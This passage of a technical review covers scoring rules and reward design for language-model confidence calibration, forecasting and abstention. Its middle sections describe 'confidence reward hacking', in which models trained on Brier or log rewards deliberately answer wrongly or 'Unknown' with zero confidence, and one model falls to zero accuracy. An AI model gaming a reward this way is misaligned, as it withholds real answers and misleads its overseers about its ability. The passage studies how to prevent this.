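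Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derive an uncertainty measure from the zero-one score instead of the log score. The log score leads to an entropy, which takes several samples to estimate, while the zero-one score requires only the probability of the most likely string. They approximate this string by greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely token at each step. Their measure, G-NLL, is the sum of those tokens' negative log probabilities. They leave out the theory's term for uncertainty about the model's parameters because it is too hard to estimate.

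Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. If the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4, greedy decoding picks "A". If the best continuation of "A" has probability 0.5, the resulting string has probability 0.3, while a string that starts with "B" and then continues with certainty has probability 0.4. The measure also does not account for meaning, so in the earlier Paris example it uses only the 0.5 for the most likely wording, not the combined 0.9.

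The researchers tested G-NLL on three question sets with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best method that used ten samples, the count-based version of semantic entropy. It came first in 10 of 12 comparisons on short phrases but only 3 of 6 on full sentences, where wording varies more. These results support G-NLL as a way to rank answers that takes little compute. They do not show that the string's probability matches the chance that the answer is right, and deriving a measure from a proper score does not guarantee that match.

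### Training on a proper score

When a model states its confidence as text, it gives a probability to each number it might write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score to this situation. If w_i is the probability of writing the number i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their tokenized Brier score is

L = Σ_i w_i (i/N − y)².

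This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. Applying the earlier derivation to each number gives the expected value

Σ_i w_i (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is a weighted average of squared distances from p. Li and colleagues prove that it is smallest when all the weight is on the number closest to p. For p = 0.7, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected penalty of 0.22, even though its average report is right. Always writing 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. The improper linear score also has its optimum at an extreme, but here the extreme is desirable because the model always writes the number closest to p.

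The proof identifies the optimum but does not show that training will reach it. A number that the model almost never writes gets little training signal, as with the calibration rewards that Wang, Luo and colleagues studied.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. They tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets, most of which require free-form answers:

| Model | Average ECE, before and after | Average AUROC, before and after |
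|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Although the training objective is a Brier score, the researchers evaluate confidence with ECE and AUROC. ECE fell and AUROC rose. The rise in AUROC shows that the models' confidence became more informative, since reporting the same confidence for every answer could have lowered ECE but would have reduced AUROC to 0.5. Qwen remained far from the theoretical optimum, with an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA even after training on questions from that dataset. Accuracy mostly changed little, though Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA.

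The calibration also depended on the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 after training on HotpotQA, but 0.23 after training on GSM8K mathematics problems. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, which suggests that a small model can help calibrate a commercial one whose weights are unavailable.

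## Can a model gain by answering wrongly on purpose?

A language model that answers in its own words affects the event it is forecasting, because its confidence is the probability that its chosen answer is correct. A weather forecaster, by contrast, cannot change whether it rains. The tests of propriety above held the answer fixed. When the model can change its answer, even a strictly proper score can reward a deliberate mistake more than an honest attempt.

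As derived earlier, a model that states its honest confidence has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that its answer is right. If its best answer has a 40% chance, its expected reward (the penalty with the sign reversed) is −0.24. The model could instead write "Unknown", or any answer that is certain to be wrong, and state a confidence of 0. The confidence then matches the outcome exactly, and the reward is 0, the highest possible. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. It can happen without any intention, because reinforcement learning (training on rewards) makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

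### A bonus for right answers

Damani and colleagues remove the incentive by adding one point for a right answer. With y for the outcome (1 or 0) and q for the stated confidence, their reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The bonus is worth p on average, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

An honest report makes the second term zero, so the average score is p². The 40% answer now scores 0.16, while a deliberate mistake still scores 0. Since p² rises with p, the model always does best by giving its most likely answer.

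The same bonus does not rescue the log score. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is −0.27 for the 40% answer. "Unknown" with confidence 0 still earns 0, because ln(1 − 0) = 0. The honest answer breaks even at about p = 0.65, and below that the deliberate mistake wins.

Suppose a model's three candidate answers have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. The table gives the expected reward for each answer with honest confidence:

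| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier alone | Log alone | Bonus plus Brier | Bonus plus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, both scores rank the answers in exactly the wrong order. With the bonus, the Brier version ranks them correctly, but the log version ranks "Unknown" above Canberra and Canberra above the other two cities.

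### What a safe reward needs

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected reward under their method is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that, when confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

They also ask which other scores would work. Let S(q, y) be the penalty from any proper scoring rule and λ the bonus for a right answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

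W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

As p rises, the honest report changes too. But a small change in the report has no effect on the expected penalty when the report is already optimal, so those terms cancel and the slope is

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The reward therefore favours better answers as long as the bonus λ is never smaller than S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra penalty that a right answer receives compared with a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough for every p.

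Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards in which the bonus can vary with confidence. A right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). They call the pair non-hackable if f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, honest confidence is optimal, and the expected reward for honest confidence never falls as p rises. They prove that this holds exactly when

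f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

where f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as confidence goes to zero. The first condition makes the score proper. The second is enough to prevent hacking because the slope of the expected reward is f(p) − g(p), and this gap is smallest at zero confidence. To check a proper reward for hacking, one therefore only has to compare what right and wrong answers earn at zero confidence:

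| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | At zero confidence, right and wrong | Deliberate mistake pays when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | Never |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −1 and 0 | Below 1 |
| Brier-1 (bonus plus Brier) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0 and 0 | Never |
| Brier-2 (Brier penalty doubled) | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −1 and 0 | Below 0.5 |
| Log-1 (bonus plus log) | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −∞ and 0 | Below 0.648 |
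| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0 and 0 | Never |

A reward based only on correctness is non-hackable in a weak sense, since it gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly. The hybrid reward shows that a reward can penalize certainty in a wrong answer without limit, as the log score does, without letting the model gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

The theory also predicts what hacking should look like. Under a strictly proper reward, the gap f(p) − g(p) grows with p, so the expected reward curves upwards and its maximum lies at one end of the available range. The best choice is therefore either the answer most likely to be correct or one with no chance of being correct. A model that games such a reward should give an answer it knows is wrong rather than its second-best guess.

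### Results with the safe reward

Damani and colleagues call this reward RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The first section gave its main result. The table adds AUROC and a second experiment, in which they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Both experiments started from the same base model.

| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
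|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the questions used for training, as the theorem predicts. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR halved the calibration error but left it at 0.21. The method also helped some models much more than others. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

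RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

An alternative is to train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. On mathematics this classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78), but it requires running two large models. RLCR reached the same AUROC when the researchers began by fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis.

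### Hacking in practice

To test training without the bonus, Damani and colleagues took the HotpotQA model they had trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0.00. On those two metrics alone, it would have ranked above every other model in the study.

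One way to prevent the collapse is to apply the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, so that the reward can't influence the answer. With this change, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's confidence mostly reflected how often it was right overall and barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

The log version of the reward failed in a toy task designed to be uncertain. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the log score, it learned to answer −1 with confidence 0 almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

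On HotpotQA, though, the log version still reached 59.5% accuracy, and the researchers saw no sign of hacking. Their test may have been poorly suited to detecting it, because they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the training questions but kept both in the test questions. A model that answered wrongly on purpose only when evidence was missing could still have scored well.

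Tan and colleagues tested the modified questions directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each reward on four datasets and sorted most of the test questions by difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent on the modified HotpotQA questions and on the hard problems in two mathematics datasets:

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
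| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.02 under Log-1 and to 0.10 under Brier-2, but only to 0.20 under Brier-1. Compared with training for correctness only, Brier-2 lost 16% of the right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, in which a deliberate mistake raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below a break-even point. That point is higher for Log-1 than for Brier-2, and Log-1 also lowered accuracy more. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

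The theory is less reliable at predicting when hacking will happen. On DeepMath, both hackable rewards drove accuracy to practically zero, even on easy problems that the model otherwise got right 53% of the time. On BigMath, Brier-2 barely reduced accuracy, although the hard problems there were well below its break-even point. On unmodified HotpotQA, no reward that included the bonus had much effect on accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

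Lower accuracy alone does not prove that a model is gaming its reward. The Brier-log hybrid is provably safe, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33% with it, compared with 53% for correctness only. A formatting habit can also lower accuracy, as Damani and colleagues found with the mathematics model that they had fine-tuned before RLCR. It often worked out the right answer to a question from another field, then wrote a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt, which told the model not to write numbers when the question was unrelated to mathematics, raised accuracy on the other datasets from 43.8% to 49.8%. Wrong answers are much better evidence of hacking when they come with near-zero confidence, as "Unknown" did.

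### Making the log score safe

The log score causes trouble only because ln c has no lower limit as c approaches zero. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest clipping, which replaces any confidence outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. They also multiply the log score by 1/ln 202 ≈ 0.19, where 1/202 is the lowest possible confidence in their experiments. A right answer at that confidence earns 1 + ln(1/202)/ln 202 = 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so the condition on right and wrong answers holds over the whole permitted range.

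With this reward, accuracy was 20.9% on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions and 42.6% on hard DeepMath problems, both close to the results with a reward for correctness only. Clipping would not have been enough without the smaller weight. At full weight, a right answer with confidence 1/202 earns −4.3, while a wrong one with the same confidence earns about zero. Right answers earn at least as much as wrong ones only when confidence is at least 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, so fixing this by clipping alone would prevent the model from ever reporting a confidence below 27%.

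Safe rewards can still push confidence in different directions. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under Brier-1, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with reporting 0.7. Under the hybrid, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 by 0.05, so a model that cannot estimate its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues constructed a series of safe rewards, ranging from ones that penalize overconfidence lightly to ones that penalize underconfidence lightly. The trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the predicted direction.

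### When the right incentive is too weak

A reward can favour an honest attempt by so little that training has almost no effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. The group, which also ran the answer-matching experiments described earlier, trained Qwen3-8B to forecast events from news reports, answering questions such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives a single guess and a probability.

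They started from the Brier score for a complete distribution over answers, which adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities. The model names only one answer, so every other answer gets probability zero. If the guess is right, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the penalty is q² for the guess plus 1 for the true answer, which received no probability. Subtracting each penalty from 1 gives

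1 − (1 − q)² for a right guess, and −q² for a wrong one.

This is exactly the RLCR reward. The bonus for correctness comes from the penalty for giving the true answer no probability, so a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose under this single-guess Brier score, although it can under the Brier score for one stated probability.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 validation questions drawn from *The Guardian*. What they call "only Brier" is the single-guess score, so their combined reward counts correctness twice:

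| Their name | Formula | Expected reward with honest confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy | y | p | Single-guess Brier score below zero |
| Only Brier score | y − (q − y)² | p² | Better Brier score and accuracy, but about 40% of outputs were "Unknown" with confidence near 0 |
| Accuracy plus Brier score | 2y − (q − y)² | p + p² | Highest accuracy, equal Brier score, about 4% "Unknown" |

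A model that scores below zero would do better by giving every guess a probability of 0. A real guess always has a higher expected reward than "Unknown", so the frequent "Unknown" answers under the second reward are not hacking, though they look like it. The difference is very small when the guess is unlikely to be right. At p = 0.05, a guess is worth 0.0025 more than "Unknown" under the single-guess score and 0.0525 more under the combined reward, 21 times as much. If a model states a confidence of 0.01 and turns out to be right, it earns only 0.02 under the single-guess score and 1.02 under the combined reward. The researchers explain that such a small reward for unlikely successes discourages the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions.

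The general condition, f(0) ≥ g(0), shows why the second point helps. Under the single-guess score, right and wrong answers earn the same at zero confidence, which only just meets the condition. The combined reward gives right answers one point more than wrong ones there, without changing which confidence is optimal. For yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the researchers used the ordinary Brier score with no bonus. On these questions the model states the probability of "yes" and has no answer to choose, so it can't gain by giving a bad one.

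On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better single-guess Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison measures the whole system, including the 52,000 new training questions, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Another approach is to let the model decline to answer and score that choice separately. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that current tests discourage declining. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

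They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula) and at 0.9 it costs 9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

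Later work rescales these scores without changing when it pays to answer. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026. As Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes it, that version gives credit for abstaining and no penalty for mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) keeps the penalty but makes the scores smaller:

| Version | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Average gain from answering |
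|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| *Nature* version | 1 | t | 0 | p − t |
| Smaller scores | 1 − t | 0 | −t | p − t |

With a single threshold, the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below t. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this kind that gave half a point for abstaining. The trained model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, about the same as the RLCR model's. But when they asked it for a numerical confidence, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

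### From abstention to the Brier score

Averaging the abstention score over all thresholds produces a reward for numerical confidence. Suppose a model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c and abstains otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds gives a non-hackable reward, provided the total weight up to each confidence is finite. Take the 2025 scores and give each threshold the weight 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1. A right answer then earns

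∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are the two values of the correctness-plus-Brier reward. The 1 − t in the weight is also the factor that turns the 2025 scores into the smaller ones in the last row of the table, so the reward is twice the unweighted average of those smaller scores over all thresholds.

Five evenly spaced thresholds are enough to check this for a model with confidence 0.6:

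| Threshold | Decision | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Answer | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | Answer | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | Answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the average | | 0.84 | −0.36 |

The formulas give the same values, 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and −0.6² = −0.36.

This also explains why a model can't gain by making a deliberate mistake. Giving a wrong answer with zero confidence amounts to abstaining at every threshold, which scores 0. A model that makes an honest attempt and reports accurate confidence answers only at thresholds where its expected score is positive, so its average score can't be below 0. Weighting all thresholds equally with the 2025 scores gives the Brier-log hybrid instead, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily because it puts more weight on high thresholds.

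### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The abstention scores assume that the model compares its chance of being right with the threshold. In the case study from the *Nature* version, as Moon reports it, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for mistakes. Models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain. On hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, their average score fell below zero.

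A model may abstain more often without following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The increase in abstention came from mentioning the option to abstain, and the threshold had almost no effect.

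Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their estimate of being right stays the same. One model did this on up to 40% of questions.

The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, gave them the threshold, and asked whether to answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Not knowing their own accuracy can't explain that result, since the prompt supplied the probability. However, these models are small, and the leading models in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold to some extent.

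A simple alternative is to use a fixed rule, rather than the model's own choice, to decide whether to keep an answer. Moon asked each model for an answer, obtained its P(True), adjusted that value using labelled questions, and kept the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of answers kept. At a threshold of 0.5, this method did better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But when the labelled questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75.

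## How can several self-named answers with probabilities be scored?

One answer with one probability does not show how a model divides the remaining probability among other answers. For example, several candidates may plausibly become Nepal's next prime minister, and a user may want a probability for each. Because the model chooses which candidates to name, the score has to handle lists that omit the right answer and probabilities that add up to less than one.

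### A Brier score for self-named outcomes

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, propose such a score. FutureSim replays the news of early 2026 day by day to AI agents, which are language models that can search for information and take other actions. For each question, an agent names up to five outcomes and gives each one a probability. The Brier skill score is

BSS = 1 − Σ_o (p(o) − y(o))²,

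where y(o) is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other. The sum covers all the named outcomes, plus the true answer with probability zero if the agent did not name it. Higher scores are better. Certainty in the right answer earns 1, no forecast earns 0, and certainty in a wrong answer earns −1. With one named outcome, this is the single-guess score described earlier.

The researchers illustrate the score with two invented forecasts for the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won:

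| Outcome | Forecast A | Squared error | Forecast B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawks | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.15 | 0.7225 |
| Chiefs | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| Bills | not named | | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 49ers | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Score | | 0.725 | | −0.075 |

Forecast B includes the winner but scores worse than no forecast. Expanding the square for the true answer gives a score of 2p(true answer) − Σp², where the sum covers the named outcomes. Σp² is 0.375 for both forecasts, so their scores differ only because the Seahawks' probability differs, and the gap is 2 × (0.55 − 0.15) = 0.80. If a team on neither list had won, both would have scored −0.375.

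To see which report is best, let π(o) be the probability that the agent really believes for each named outcome, and r the probability that none of them is right. The expected score is

Σ π(o) × [2p(o) − Σp²] − r × Σp²
= 2 Σ π(o)p(o) − Σp²
= Σ π(o)² − Σ (p(o) − π(o))².

The second line follows because the π(o) and r add up to one. The last line is the squared length of the true belief vector minus the squared distance between that vector and the report. Only the distance depends on the reported probabilities, and it is zero only when they match the true beliefs. The score is therefore strictly proper for a given list of outcomes.

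The probabilities do not have to add up to one. On their project page, Goel and colleagues show a forecast by GPT 5.5 for the Nepal question that gave Balendra Shah a probability of 0.34 and four other candidates 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. These add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for everyone else. If these were the model's real beliefs, its expected score was 0.171, and scaling them up to a total of one would have lowered it to 0.156. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast scored 0.51.

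With honest probabilities, each outcome an agent names adds the square of that outcome's probability to the expected score, so an agent limited to five should name the five most likely. Leaving out a 5% outcome lowers the expected score by only 0.0025. Naming an outcome that is certain to be wrong adds nothing, so an agent can't raise its expected score by including deliberate mistakes.

The proof assumes that the named outcomes all differ in meaning. It also assumes that the answer matcher pairs each outcome with at most one possible true answer, and each true answer with at most one named outcome. Duplicate or vague outcomes break these assumptions.

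Benchmarks that supply the outcomes avoid this problem and have a different baseline. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), spreading probability evenly over K offered outcomes gives a Brier penalty of 1 − 1/K. With five outcomes, the penalty is 0.8, or a skill score of 0.2. An agent that names five outcomes itself and gives each a probability of 0.2 also scores 0.2 if one is right, but −0.2 if none is.

### Why the log score needs "something else"

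The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. If the agent did not name the true answer, that probability is zero and the score is minus infinity. An extra "something else" category can hold any leftover probability. If an unnamed team had won, Forecast A would have scored ln 0.10 = −2.30 with this category, but Forecast B would still have scored minus infinity because it had no probability left over.

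*WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses a simple version of this for multiple-choice questions. It uses only the model's confidence in the option the model selected. When that option is wrong, the log score uses one minus the confidence, in effect treating all the other options as "something else".

However, if the agent chooses which answers to name, it can use the extra category to game the score in a new way. If it names nothing and gives "something else" a probability of 1, it always scores ln 1 = 0, the maximum. Naming candidates splits that category into smaller ones, which never raises the expected log score and usually lowers it. This kind of log score therefore needs either a fixed list of outcomes or a large enough reward for naming the right answer.

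The Brier skill score avoids the problem by giving no credit for leftover probability. Goel and colleagues also tell agents not to submit placeholders such as "Unknown" or "Other". The matcher rejects them, so any probability on a placeholder only increases Σp².

### How current agents score

FutureSim has 330 questions based on *Al Jazeera* articles, with answers that became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agents could search millions of news articles published up to the simulated date. GPT 5.5 did best, and its top outcome was right on about 25% of questions. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus all had negative Brier skill scores in their recommended software setups, which means submitting nothing would have scored higher. Their scores became positive when the researchers added memory tools and instructions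 on how to forecast.

Among GPT 5.5's wrong final forecasts, 27.4% gave the top outcome a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% gave it at least 0.75. A calibrated forecaster would make fewer confident mistakes. The model was wrong on about 248 questions, including roughly 23 errors at 0.75 or above and 45 between 0.5 and 0.75. A calibrated forecaster has at least three right answers per error in the higher range and at least one per error in the lower range, so the model would have needed at least 3 × 23 + 45 = 114 right answers at those confidence levels. It had about 82 right answers in total.

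GLM 5.1 was more cautious, giving only 3.7% of its wrong answers a probability above 0.5, but it rarely updated its forecasts and scored poorly. Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on just 36.7% of the questions. Its negative average must come from those forecasts, because each unanswered question counts as zero.

Higher accuracy did not always bring a better score. When the researchers asked GPT 5.5 each question separately, one day before the answer became known, its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% in the full simulation, but its Brier skill score did not improve. They attribute this to how it divided probability among the outcomes. In another run, they stopped adding new articles after the first day. The agent grew more confident without new evidence, and its score eventually turned negative.

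### Training a model to name several answers

The group that developed RLCR, the correctness-plus-Brier reward described earlier, has extended it to several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If y_i is 1 when answer i is right and 0 otherwise, the reward for Multi-Answer RLCR is

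R = Σ y_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − y_i)².

For questions with one right answer, the Brier skill score has almost the same form, Σ y_i − Σ (q_i − y_i)². It differs only in adding up the squared errors, which Puri and colleagues average instead. Averaging gives more weight to finding a right answer. With K = 3, an extra answer that has a 10% chance of being right raises the expected reward by 0.07, compared with 0.01 under the Brier skill score. Averaging also weakens the incentive to report honest confidence, because overstating one confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.03 instead of 0.09.

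The reward also applies when several answers can be correct at once, as in a list of plausible diagnoses. Each correct answer then earns a point, and the confidences can add up to more than one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets: medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed, and short programming tasks (MBPP). They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR, which they sampled three times to get a set of the same size:

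| Dataset | Training | Right answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | Tokens per set | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 | 0.31 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 | 0.53 |
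| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 | 0.37 |

The three-answer model found more correct answers on every dataset and used less than half as many tokens. Its top answer became more accurate on two of the three datasets, but on diagnosis its accuracy fell from 55% to 43%. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to check might accept that drop, but a user who reads only the first answer would be worse off.

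Calibration got worse on HotpotQA. The model's three confidences tended to add up to one, although only 27% of its answer sets contained the right answer. Puri and colleagues say that training could in principle have corrected this, but the model did not explore lower totals enough. The same problem affects single stated confidences that cluster at high values. The smaller weight on calibration may also have contributed to the worse calibration on HotpotQA.

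### Scores that need only samples

A model's sampled answers also form a distribution over several answers, even if it never states a probability. Kernel scores can evaluate that distribution directly. A kernel is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two answers are. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, use the definition

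S(P, y) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, y)],

where X and X′ are two independent samples from the model's distribution P, y is the true answer and E denotes an average. Lower scores are better. The second term rewards samples that resemble the true answer, while the first penalizes samples for resembling one another. Without the first term, a model would do best by always giving whichever answer was most similar to the truth on average.

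The simplest kernel for free-form answers is 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If P_c is the probability of meaning cluster c, two samples agree with probability ΣP_c², and one sample matches the true answer with probability P_true. The score is therefore

ΣP_c² − 2P_true = Σ (P_c − y_c)² − 1,

where y_c is 1 for the true cluster and 0 for the others. This is the Brier score over meaning clusters, minus a constant. It is also the Brier skill score with its sign reversed.

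In the earlier Australian example, ten samples gave Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different samples, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 agree, so the first term is 0.40. Six of the ten match the true answer, so the score is 0.40 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.80. Summing the squared shares instead would give 0.46 for the first term. This method overestimates the term on average because it also compares each sample with itself.

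Kernel scores are proper for the same reason as the Brier skill score. If Q is the true distribution of answers, the expected score equals the squared distance between P and Q, as measured by the kernel, minus a term that depends only on Q. With the same-meaning kernel, this distance depends only on the cluster totals, so a model that always writes "Paris" and one that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" get the same score. The score is therefore strictly proper over meanings but only proper over strings. This is an advantage when judging confidence in an answer, because wording should not matter.

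The proof requires that the kernel never produce a negative squared distance. An inconsistent matcher can violate this condition. Suppose it treats A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. If each is the true answer a third of the time, honest sampling has an expected score of −0.78. Sampling only A and C, half the time each, has an expected score of −0.83, and since lower is better, the model gains by never giving B.

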